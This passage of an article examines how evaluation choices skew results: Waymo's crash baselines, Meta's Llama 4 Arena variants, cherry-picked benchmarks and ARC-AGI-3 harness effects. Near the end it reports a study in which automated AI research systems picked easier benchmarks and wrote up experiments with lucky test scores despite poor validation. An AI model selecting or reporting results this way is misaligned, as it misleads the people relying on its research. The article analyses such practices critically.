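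The opponents or tasks need to be hard enough to reveal a drop in ability. On the Elo scale, which chess uses to predict results from differences in strength, a player who loses 200 points might see their expected score fall only from 99% to 97% against much weaker opponents. Against equals, the same loss lowers it from 50% to 24%. A 99% win rate against the public could therefore hide a large decline in strength.

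Developers also have to decide whether to retrain the system after each change. Testing it without retraining measures how well its existing skill transfers, while testing it after retraining measures whether the method can handle the harder version and how much training that takes. OpenAI's attempt with 25 heroes involved retraining, so its result depends on how long the company was willing to train.

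Some simplifications interact, so evaluators need a final test with all of them removed. Suppose a game-playing system keeps 90% of its original score when it has to move a camera, and 80% when its actions are limited. If the effects multiplied, it would keep 72% under both conditions. But moving the camera uses up actions, so the true figure could be much lower. SHRDLU is a harder case because a question about trading might require knowledge of property, promises and people all at once, and nobody could restore those to its simplified world one by one.

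Small worlds can still be hard. The puzzle games in the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, for example, look simple but come without instructions. A language model may also perform poorly in an old toy world after a change that would barely affect a conventional program.

*A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested how well o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, could plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model solved 97.8% of 600 standard problems. When the researchers replaced the usual names for objects and actions with misleading words, leaving the logic of each problem intact, the score fell to 52.8%. With random strings of letters, it was 37.3%. In a separate test with the ordinary words but larger problems, which required at least 20 moves, the model solved about 24%.

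Much of the models' performance had therefore depended on familiar vocabulary and short plans. These scores are too old to show what models can do in 2026. But because the researchers changed the wording and the problem size separately, they could measure the effect of each, which they could not have done with a single score on a harder test.

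## Driverless cars on chosen roads

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It chooses the cities they serve, the roads they use and the conditions they drive in. People drive on a much wider range of roads, in snow as well as sunshine. If Waymo's cars have fewer crashes per mile than the average American driver, the difference may come from the roads rather than the driving.

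Researchers adjust the human baseline for driverless taxis by estimating how often people would crash if they drove where and when the taxis do. They do this because a taxi company can't responsibly risk injuries by testing its cars on unsuitable roads, whereas OpenAI could restore a missing rule to Dota 2 and play again.

Crash risk depends heavily on the choice of roads. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compared human drivers across the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. Their rate of fatal crashes was 2.3 times higher on surface streets (roads other than freeways) than on freeways. On surface streets, the rate in Memphis was 8.4 times the rate in Boston.

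### Weighting the human crash rate

The adjustment starts by dividing all driving into categories, such as "surface streets in central Phoenix on weekend nights". For each category i, researchers need the human crash rate, hᵢ, and the share of the fleet's miles that fall into it, wᵢ. Then

adjusted human rate = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ.

This is the crash rate people would have if they spread their miles across places and times as the fleet does.

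Here is an invented example with two categories.

| | City streets | Freeways | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crashes per million miles | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Share of human miles | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Fleet crashes per million miles | 2 | No miles driven | 2 |
| Share of fleet miles | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The adjusted human rate is 1 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 4, so the fleet, with a rate of 2, is 50% safer than people on the same streets. Against the unadjusted human average of 2.5, it looks only 20% safer.

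The adjustment can also work against a developer. Suppose another fleet drives only on freeways and has 1.5 crashes per million miles. That rate is 40% lower than the average driver's, but 50% higher than the rate for people driving on freeways.

In Waymo's case, adjusting human crash rates for place, hour and day of the week helps the company. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, made this adjustment in a study of 127 million driverless miles through September 2025. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 a.m., when people drive only 1.5% of their miles. Waymo drives about four times that share overnight, because people want taxis after a night out.

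People who drove at the same places and times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver in the same counties, depending on crash severity. Compared with this adjusted rate, Waymo had 82% fewer crashes with injuries (95% confidence interval 77% to 88%). Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly 69% to 75%.

### Counting the same crashes

The two crash counts also have to cover the same kinds of crash. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators of driverless cars to report any physical contact. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and they often don't report it even then. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by car insurers, reviewed reports of 736 driverless-car crashes and judged that 78% were too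 minor for a reasonable person to have told the police. Comparing the raw counts would have made driverless cars look far more dangerous than they were.

Waymo handles this by focusing on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook. It also corrects the human figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 makes the human rate 47% higher.

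Another possible error is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There was one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's record resembles that of a single driver, because its cars mostly hit vehicles from outside the fleet. Comparing that record with human crashes per mile would make the fleet look twice as bad as equally good human drivers. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers.

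Matching definitions can also leave out some harm. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other but not the Waymo, the crash isn't counted as Waymo's. Police data leave out the same kind of crash for human drivers, so the comparison is fair, but it would miss any tendency of Waymo cars to cause crashes among other cars.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's own analysis found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than the adjusted human rate would predict, or 841 fewer. These are its figures for each area, in vehicles involved in such crashes per million miles:

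| Area | Waymo | Adjusted human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate in its worst city was less than twice the rate in its best, while the human rate varied more than threefold. The differences in the last column therefore depend more on the human baseline than on Waymo's performance. This analysis adjusts for place but not for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look somewhat worse than it should.

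The overall figure is based on about 180 Waymo crashes, and random variation in a count of that size gives a range of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction. The correction for unreported crashes matters more, because without it the reduction would be about 74%. But crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82% less frequent, and Waymo did not apply that correction to them.

There is less evidence about the worst crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, based on only about three such crashes involving its own cars. It says it still hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately.

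The human baseline is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating that average doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Human drivers also have older cars on average, but this seems to explain little of the gap. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than all human-driven cars and 86% fewer than recent human-driven models.

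The claim should include two other conditions. Waymo's cars can request advice from a person at a remote center when a scene is unclear, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and these helpers together. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also noted that the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has already mapped. A detailed map also helped the Tesla in the 2016 film, but Waymo's cars have one on every passenger ride.

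### An outside check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study, compared Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 through 2024. Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

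For crashes with known injuries, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure. Seven other Waymo crashes were of unknown severity. If all seven had injured someone, the reduction would still be about 72%.

This is good support because Teoh and colleagues used a different method. They classified the crashes themselves from the federal reports, counted doubtful cases against Waymo and didn't raise the human rate for unreported crashes. The check still wasn't fully independent, because they had to use Waymo's mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo employees on a checklist for studies of this kind. The study also covers about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's total through June 2026.

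The two analyses differ most on San Francisco, where the IIHS researchers found only 35% fewer crashes of all severities. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent judgments about which crashes were reportable might explain this. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of 76%, compared with Waymo's 90%. The IIHS human baseline was about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's human baseline was 6.71.

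Part of this fivefold gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Geography is probably another reason, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The years and the estimates of human mileage also differ. Against the lower baseline, Waymo's current rate of 0.67 in San Francisco would be just over half the human rate, which is still an advantage but much smaller than the 90% reduction.

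In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate. That figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is almost no evidence either way.

No adjustment makes the human data match Waymo's in every respect. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from the human data, but 48% of the Waymo crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo's cars may have spent more of their time on slow streets. Correcting for this requires knowing how many miles Waymo's cars and the human drivers each drove at each speed limit.

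There were also no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in these areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles on surface streets, so a fleet as dangerous as they are would have had about a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over the same distance.

Waymo is the only company in the study with a crash rate, because other companies published little or no mileage. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that were possibly serious enough to report, but there isn't enough mileage data to calculate a rate. This may create a selection effect, since a company with a bad record has less reason to publish its mileage. Waymo's results therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence about driverless cars in general.

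### The freeway ban of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. One had also tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them.

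The order covered only California, where Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year, but the company stopped them everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported that Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars kept running on surface streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the California restriction would last until Waymo corrected the problems.

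None of this contradicts the 82%. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Freeways have a weight of zero in the formula, so the result would be the same however well or badly the cars drove there. The IIHS study also leaves out interstates and freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in its data happened.

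These incidents might not have appeared in crash counts even if the counts had included freeways. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone does not raise its crash rate, though it may endanger the people working there.

The ban is a reason not to assume that Waymo's advantage on city streets carries over to freeways, but it doesn't measure freeway safety. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and a handful of incidents without a mileage figure doesn't give a rate. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on surface streets, but freeways may still be harder for a machine that misreads a lane closure.

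A claim about driving in general needs the opposite weighting. Researchers would take the fleet's own crash rate on each type of road and multiply it by the share of *human* miles driven there. In the invented example, the fleet has 2 crashes per million miles on city streets and an unknown rate, f, on freeways. If it drove wherever people drive, its overall rate would be

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × f.

This equals the human average of 2.5 when f = 3. The fleet could therefore crash almost three times as often as people do on freeways and still be slightly safer overall. If f is above 3, the fleet would be more dangerous overall, despite halving crashes on city streets. The fleet has driven no freeway miles, so there is no way to tell which is true.

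Waymo's evidence strongly supports the claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the surface streets it serves. IIHS president David Harkey similarly called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The broader claim that Waymo drives more safely than people would also need results from freeways, and from places with snow, which the cities in its analysis rarely get. Waymo plans to report freeway results separately once its cars have driven enough miles there, but they can't add more until the pause ends.

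## Llama 4 and the choice of which benchmark results to publish

Companies that release a language model usually publish its scores on a set of benchmarks, but outsiders rarely learn how many versions the company tested or which scores it left out. Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 is an exception, because one score came from a public website whose records other researchers could study.

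### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

On Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena, anyone can type a prompt and receive answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Users keep asking new questions, so a developer can't simply train a model on an answer key.

A plain win rate would be unfair, since some models face stronger opponents than others. As Singh, Nan and colleagues explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a positive strength π. The probability that model i beats model j is

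P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

LMArena estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to an Elo-like scale, on which a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes against its rival. The score measures which answers people prefer, so accuracy can raise it, but so can a friendly tone or neat formatting.

### The two versions of Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd*, posted on April 5, 2025, introduced two models that anyone could download, Scout and the larger Maverick. The post credited Maverick with a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" and cited a score of 1417 on the Arena for "an experimental chat version". That score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

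Nobody could download the experimental version. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), researchers found a note in Meta's materials that the company had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who had been impressed by its second-place ranking, told the site, "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on."

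LMArena responded within days. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model, published more than 2,000 of its matchups, and added the downloadable version to the site. In the matchups, the experimental version tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) followed the rankings:

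| Version of Maverick | Rank on the Arena |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, after a statistical correction for length and formatting | 5th |
| Released | 32nd |

The 32nd place makes the released model look worse than it was. Neighboring models often had nearly equal scores, and the same ranking put Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet below an older Qwen model. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page ranks the released version 15th of 101 models at the time of its release, based on an index of many benchmarks. The released version was a respectable model, but it had not earned second place on the Arena.

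Meta's spokesperson said that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that the experimental Maverick also did well on LMArena. The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules. A few weeks later, LMArena wrote that it had always published results only for publicly available models, but the experimental Maverick was not publicly available.

Some people also accused Meta of training the models on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its work on generative AI, denied this and blamed uneven results on services that were still setting the models up. At least one early evaluation did understate the models' performance, because the testing company Artificial Analysis rejected multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". When the company began accepting them, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

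In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", which suggests that the practice went beyond the Arena. But LeCun may not have seen the testing himself. He had said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remarks also don't support the accusation of training on test questions, which is a separate matter from using different models for different benchmarks.

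### Twenty-seven private variants

Singh and colleagues studied about 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the Arena, and they disclosed this connection. They found that LMArena let developers test unreleased models under false names and then publish only the score they preferred.

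*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google, in a sample of about 5,800 matchups collected between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate image leaderboard. The paper found none from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew private testing was an option. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Both accounts may be accurate, since a policy open to everyone can still mostly help companies with dozens of variants to test.

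Publishing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each variant has the same true score, and its measured score differs from that by a normally distributed error with standard error σ. The best of n measured scores will then on average be

true score + cₙ × σ,

where cₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, cₙ is almost exactly 2.

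The size of σ depends on the number of votes. After 3,000 votes in evenly matched contests, a model's win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or about 0.9 percentage points. One percentage point corresponds to about 7 points on the Arena's scale, so σ is roughly 6.3 points. This estimate ignores ties and the uncertainty in opponents' scores.

| Equally good variants tested | cₙ | Expected boost after 3,000 votes |
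|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

LMArena's own analysis found a boost of around 11 points for 50 variants and 3,000 votes, close to the last row. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger effects, but their paper reports them inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depended on a spread in the variants' scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The formula supports this objection, because a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a spread of about 65 points, ten times the error that 3,000 votes would produce.

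The researchers also tried the practice on the real Arena. They submitted two copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one still benefits from the noise.

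Two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, this gap is about twice its standard error, so users may really have preferred the higher-scoring version.

### Luck and real differences between variants

Most developers test variants that do differ. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score will on average exceed the variants' mean by

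cₙ × √(σ² + τ²),

and the share of this gain that reflects a truly higher score is τ²/(σ² + τ²). With 27 variants, σ = 6 and τ = 20, the total gain is about 42 points, and 92% of it is real. LMArena was therefore right to say that a large boost has to come from a better model, at least if "better" means more popular with Arena voters.

Luck can't explain much of Maverick's fall from second place to 32nd. In the test with identical copies, 17 points spanned about five places, so a lucky 13 points might move a model a few places, though the spacing varies across the leaderboard. Meta's deliberate tuning for conversation probably mattered much more. That tuning would have been a legitimate improvement if Meta had released the tuned model, because users would have received the model that voters liked.

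LMArena also argued that the lucky part of a score disappears as new people vote. This is true in the long run, but companies announce the first score. LMArena had been publishing scores for privately tested models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If a developer had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena now planned to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 more votes came in after release. If the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones only halve the bias, while a score based on the new votes alone would remove it. Singh and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, under which LMArena would permanently publish every variant's score and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

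### Training on the Arena's questions

Private testing also gives a developer a supply of real prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena complained that the paper put the share for open models at only 8.8%, when the official figure was 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as open. The paper's published figure of 8.9% covers fully open-source models, and it lists another 29.7% for models that people can download but that are not otherwise fully public, for a total of 38.6%.

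The prompts could help because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, so the Arena data did not improve the model generally.

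LMArena pointed out that an AI model, not people, judges the answers in ArenaHard. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with those of the real Arena. That correlation comes from comparing ordinary models, though, and it might be weaker for a model trained on Arena prompts. The experiment is good evidence that such training can sharply raise a score on similar prompts. It doesn't establish how many places a model would gain in a ranking based on human votes, or that any company trained its models this way.

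### Choosing the benchmarks

A company with only one version of a model can still choose which tests to report. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens of text at once. As evidence it cited a "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find a particular item in a very long text, and a measure of how well the model predicted computer code. Fiction.live, a storytelling site, asked models questions about long stories that required keeping track of events and what each character knew. With 120,000 tokens of text, Scout got 15.6% right and Maverick 28.1%, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Readers could easily take Meta's tests as evidence that Scout understood long texts, when they only supported a claim about finding things in them.

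Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much such choices can affect rankings in time-series forecasting, which predicts future values of a quantity such as electricity demand from its past values. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, they ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 commonly used datasets, then looked for small groups of datasets on which each method would rank well. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, so there are many chances for one group to make even a mediocre method look good.

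| Datasets reported | Methods that could rank first | Methods that could rank in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 54% (7 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) |
| 4 | 46% (6 of 13) | 77% (10 of 13) |
| 6 | Not given | 77% (10 of 13) |

Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets. Choosing datasets selectively helped inconsistent methods the most. One of these, TCN, ranked anywhere from 1st to 13th depending on the dataset, but a researcher could present it as the best method by choosing six favorable datasets. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

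These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, and Roque and colleagues didn't measure how often anyone does it. Readers usually can't tell whether a paper's researchers chose datasets to favor their method. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of datasets for time series classification, includes a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of every series. It clearly beat the standard method on twenty datasets that the researchers had picked, but not across the whole archive. The researchers note that a reader who saw only those twenty results couldn't know whether someone had chosen them before or after running the tests.

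### Do automated researchers pick easy tests?

AI systems now run experiments and write papers, so they also choose benchmarks. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory. The team invented a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes and built 20 benchmarks from it, at five levels of difficulty. They gave the benchmarks random names, shuffled their order in each run, and told the systems to choose four.

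In half of the runs, the systems also saw an invented "best known score" for each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones. Without these scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose about evenly from the five difficulty levels, and 18.0% of its choices were from the easiest. With them, that share rose to 47.1%. Agent Laboratory showed no preference for easy benchmarks. It took the first four benchmarks on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, and in 79.6% without the scores.

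The only change was whether the systems saw the scores, so seeing them must have caused The AI Scientist v2's shift toward easy tests. It is less clear that the shift would make its work look better, because a method usually scores higher on an easy benchmark but the best known score it has to beat is also higher.

Luo and colleagues found a more worrying bias in how both systems chose which experiments to write up. The systems favored experiments with high scores on the final test, even when the results from training and a separate validation set were poor. This is the same error as publishing the luckiest of 27 variants, and an automated system can repeat it very quickly. Both systems ran on models that were current in 2025, so systems running on newer models may choose differently.

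### Other ways to tilt a comparison

Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can distort a reported result without amounting to fraud. They sort most of them into three families: contamination, cherry-picking (choosing favorable settings or weak competitors) and misreporting (errors and omissions in describing what was done). Their examples include these:

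| Practice | Family | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test questions | Contamination | Gemini 1.0 Ultra's score on a programming test rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after one exposure to it |
| Choosing a weak rival | Cherry-picking | Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 when the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available |
| Unequal prompts or attempts | Cherry-picking | Google gave Gemini a majority vote over 32 answers on a math test, but used a GPT-4 Turbo score without one |
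| Choosing the harness | Cherry-picking | A Llama model scored about 30% lower on MMLU with one harness than with two others |
| Keeping a lucky run | Cherry-picking | The best of 10,000 random starting points gave a spurious gain of 1.82% in image recognition |
| Reporting a single run | Misreporting | Scores on a hard science test can differ by as much as 10% over ten runs |
| Understating a model's size | Misreporting | Google's Gemma 7B has 8.54 billion parameters, not 7 billion |

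Many of these practices can happen by accident, and some have no perfect remedy. For example, using the same prompt for every model may suit one and hold another back, but if each developer writes its own prompt, it can try dozens and keep the best. Leech and colleagues collected examples to show that each practice is possible, but didn't estimate how common any of them is.

Meta's choice of rivals also affected how strong the Llama 4 models looked in the announcement. Meta wrote that Behemoth, a larger model still in training, outperformed GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on "several" science and math benchmarks. It didn't name Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was then first on the Arena. Comparing the cheaper Maverick with Google's cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash was reasonable, but Meta presented Behemoth as one of the smartest models in the world, which made the omission of Gemini 2.5 Pro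 more important.

Outsiders can sometimes expose an unequal comparison by repeating the test. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accused OpenAI of gaming the benchmark but accepted that its changes to the test might be defensible. The gap alone doesn't show whether OpenAI gamed the benchmark, because Cuadron's setup may have lowered the model's score. But it does mean readers shouldn't rank OpenAI's figure against scores that other companies got with different setups.

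### What the scores in a 2026 release leave out

Even a complete table of scores depends on the quality of the benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks for unclear instructions, missing resources and faulty grading. The benchmarks came from five recent releases, including those of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and from a major AI conference. The agent found a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but more than 41% in both medicine and safety.

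The 25.7% is a rough estimate, because the agent made mistakes too. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at a computer's command line, a version of the agent that could also read records of past attempts found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. Only 58% of its findings clearly matched one of those fixes, although some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

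Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed how the models ranked. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified internally because its grading is unreliable. So a company may have a good reason to drop a benchmark from its table, but a reader who sees only the new table can't tell whether the company is hiding a bad score.

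Wang and colleagues started from benchmarks that companies had reported, so their audit couldn't count the ones that companies ran but didn't report. A table of scores also doesn't show who paid for a test. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and that neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, made this public until OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Branford and Kraft write that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", which goes too far, because somebody has to pay for hard tests and the funding doesn't show that OpenAI trained on this one. But the funding was a reason to want a held-out test, and readers couldn't ask for one while the arrangement was secret.

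More disclosure would make selective reporting easier to catch. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could find the faults they had studied in papers written by automated research systems. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, with only the finished paper, and rose to 74% with the code and the full record of the experiments. A release table usually contains less information than a paper, so readers are unlikely to spot selective reporting unless the company also states how many variants and benchmarks it tried.

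## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two test setups, two scores

The choice of harness can produce a large gap in scores even with a single version of a model, whereas Meta's two Maverick scores came from two versions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzle games with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the one that kept more of its earlier work from one move to the next.

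### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 turn-based games, in March 2026. The player sees a 64×64 grid of colored cells and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. In one game, players have to work out that they are carrying a symbol, that it must match a target in shape and color, that a marker rotates it, and that their energy is running out. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures so that players would have to reason instead of relying on what they already knew.

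Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, and keeps another 55 fully private for a yearly competition. The semi-private games are held out but slightly exposed, because they pass through the model developers' servers.

For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played in 90-minute sessions at a test center in San Francisco. Each person got one attempt per game. ARC Prize calls the benchmark "100% solvable by humans" because it kept only games that at least two people finished. That doesn't mean a typical person can solve every game. On the public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended with the player finishing the game. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished one of the hardest.

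### Scoring moves against people's moves

The score, called Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many moves an agent needs. If the agent finishes a level in *a* moves and the human baseline is *h* moves, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The baseline is the median among people who finished the level, so it is stricter than a median of all participants would be. ARC Prize first used the second-best person's result, but switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky run could set the baseline. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished, and the benchmark score is the average over all games.

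Suppose a game has six levels with a human baseline of 20 moves each. An agent finishes the first two levels in 20 moves each and the next two in 40 moves each, then gets stuck. Its score is

(1×1 + 2×1 + 3×¼ + 4×¼) / (1+2+3+4+5+6) = 4.75/21,

or about 23%, although it finished four of the six levels. Squaring also exaggerates improvements. If a slow agent cuts its moves on a level by 40%, its score for that level nearly triples.

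A score of 100% is therefore above the average human tester's score, which OpenAI estimated at 48% from the published human games.

### What the standard harness kept and discarded

On each turn, ARC Prize's standard harness sent the model the current board and a record of earlier boards, moves and notes. The model reasoned privately and then wrote a reply that ended with a move. The harness played the move and added the reply to the record, but discarded the private reasoning. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

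A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most about 42 boards. The human baseline for the public games averages about 94 moves per level. A model that took that many moves could therefore lose information about the start of a level before finishing it, unless it kept copying what it had learned into its notes.

The original instructions included the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", but GPT and Gemini models tended to reply with only a move and no notes. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a new prompt explicitly stating that notes would carry forward. ARC Prize didn't retest six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The launch scores of GPT-5.4 (0.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.4%) may therefore be somewhat too low.

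In July 2026, OpenAI changed two settings for running GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The first, retained reasoning, gave the model its earlier private reasoning along with the record of moves. The second, compaction, summarized a conversation that had grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. With these changes, the model no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and that it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

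The score squares efficiency, so it can triple without the model solving three times as many levels. But the model did get further in at least one game, where it solved all six levels and no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first. One score was measured with both settings off and the other with both on, so the two scores don't show how much each setting contributed.

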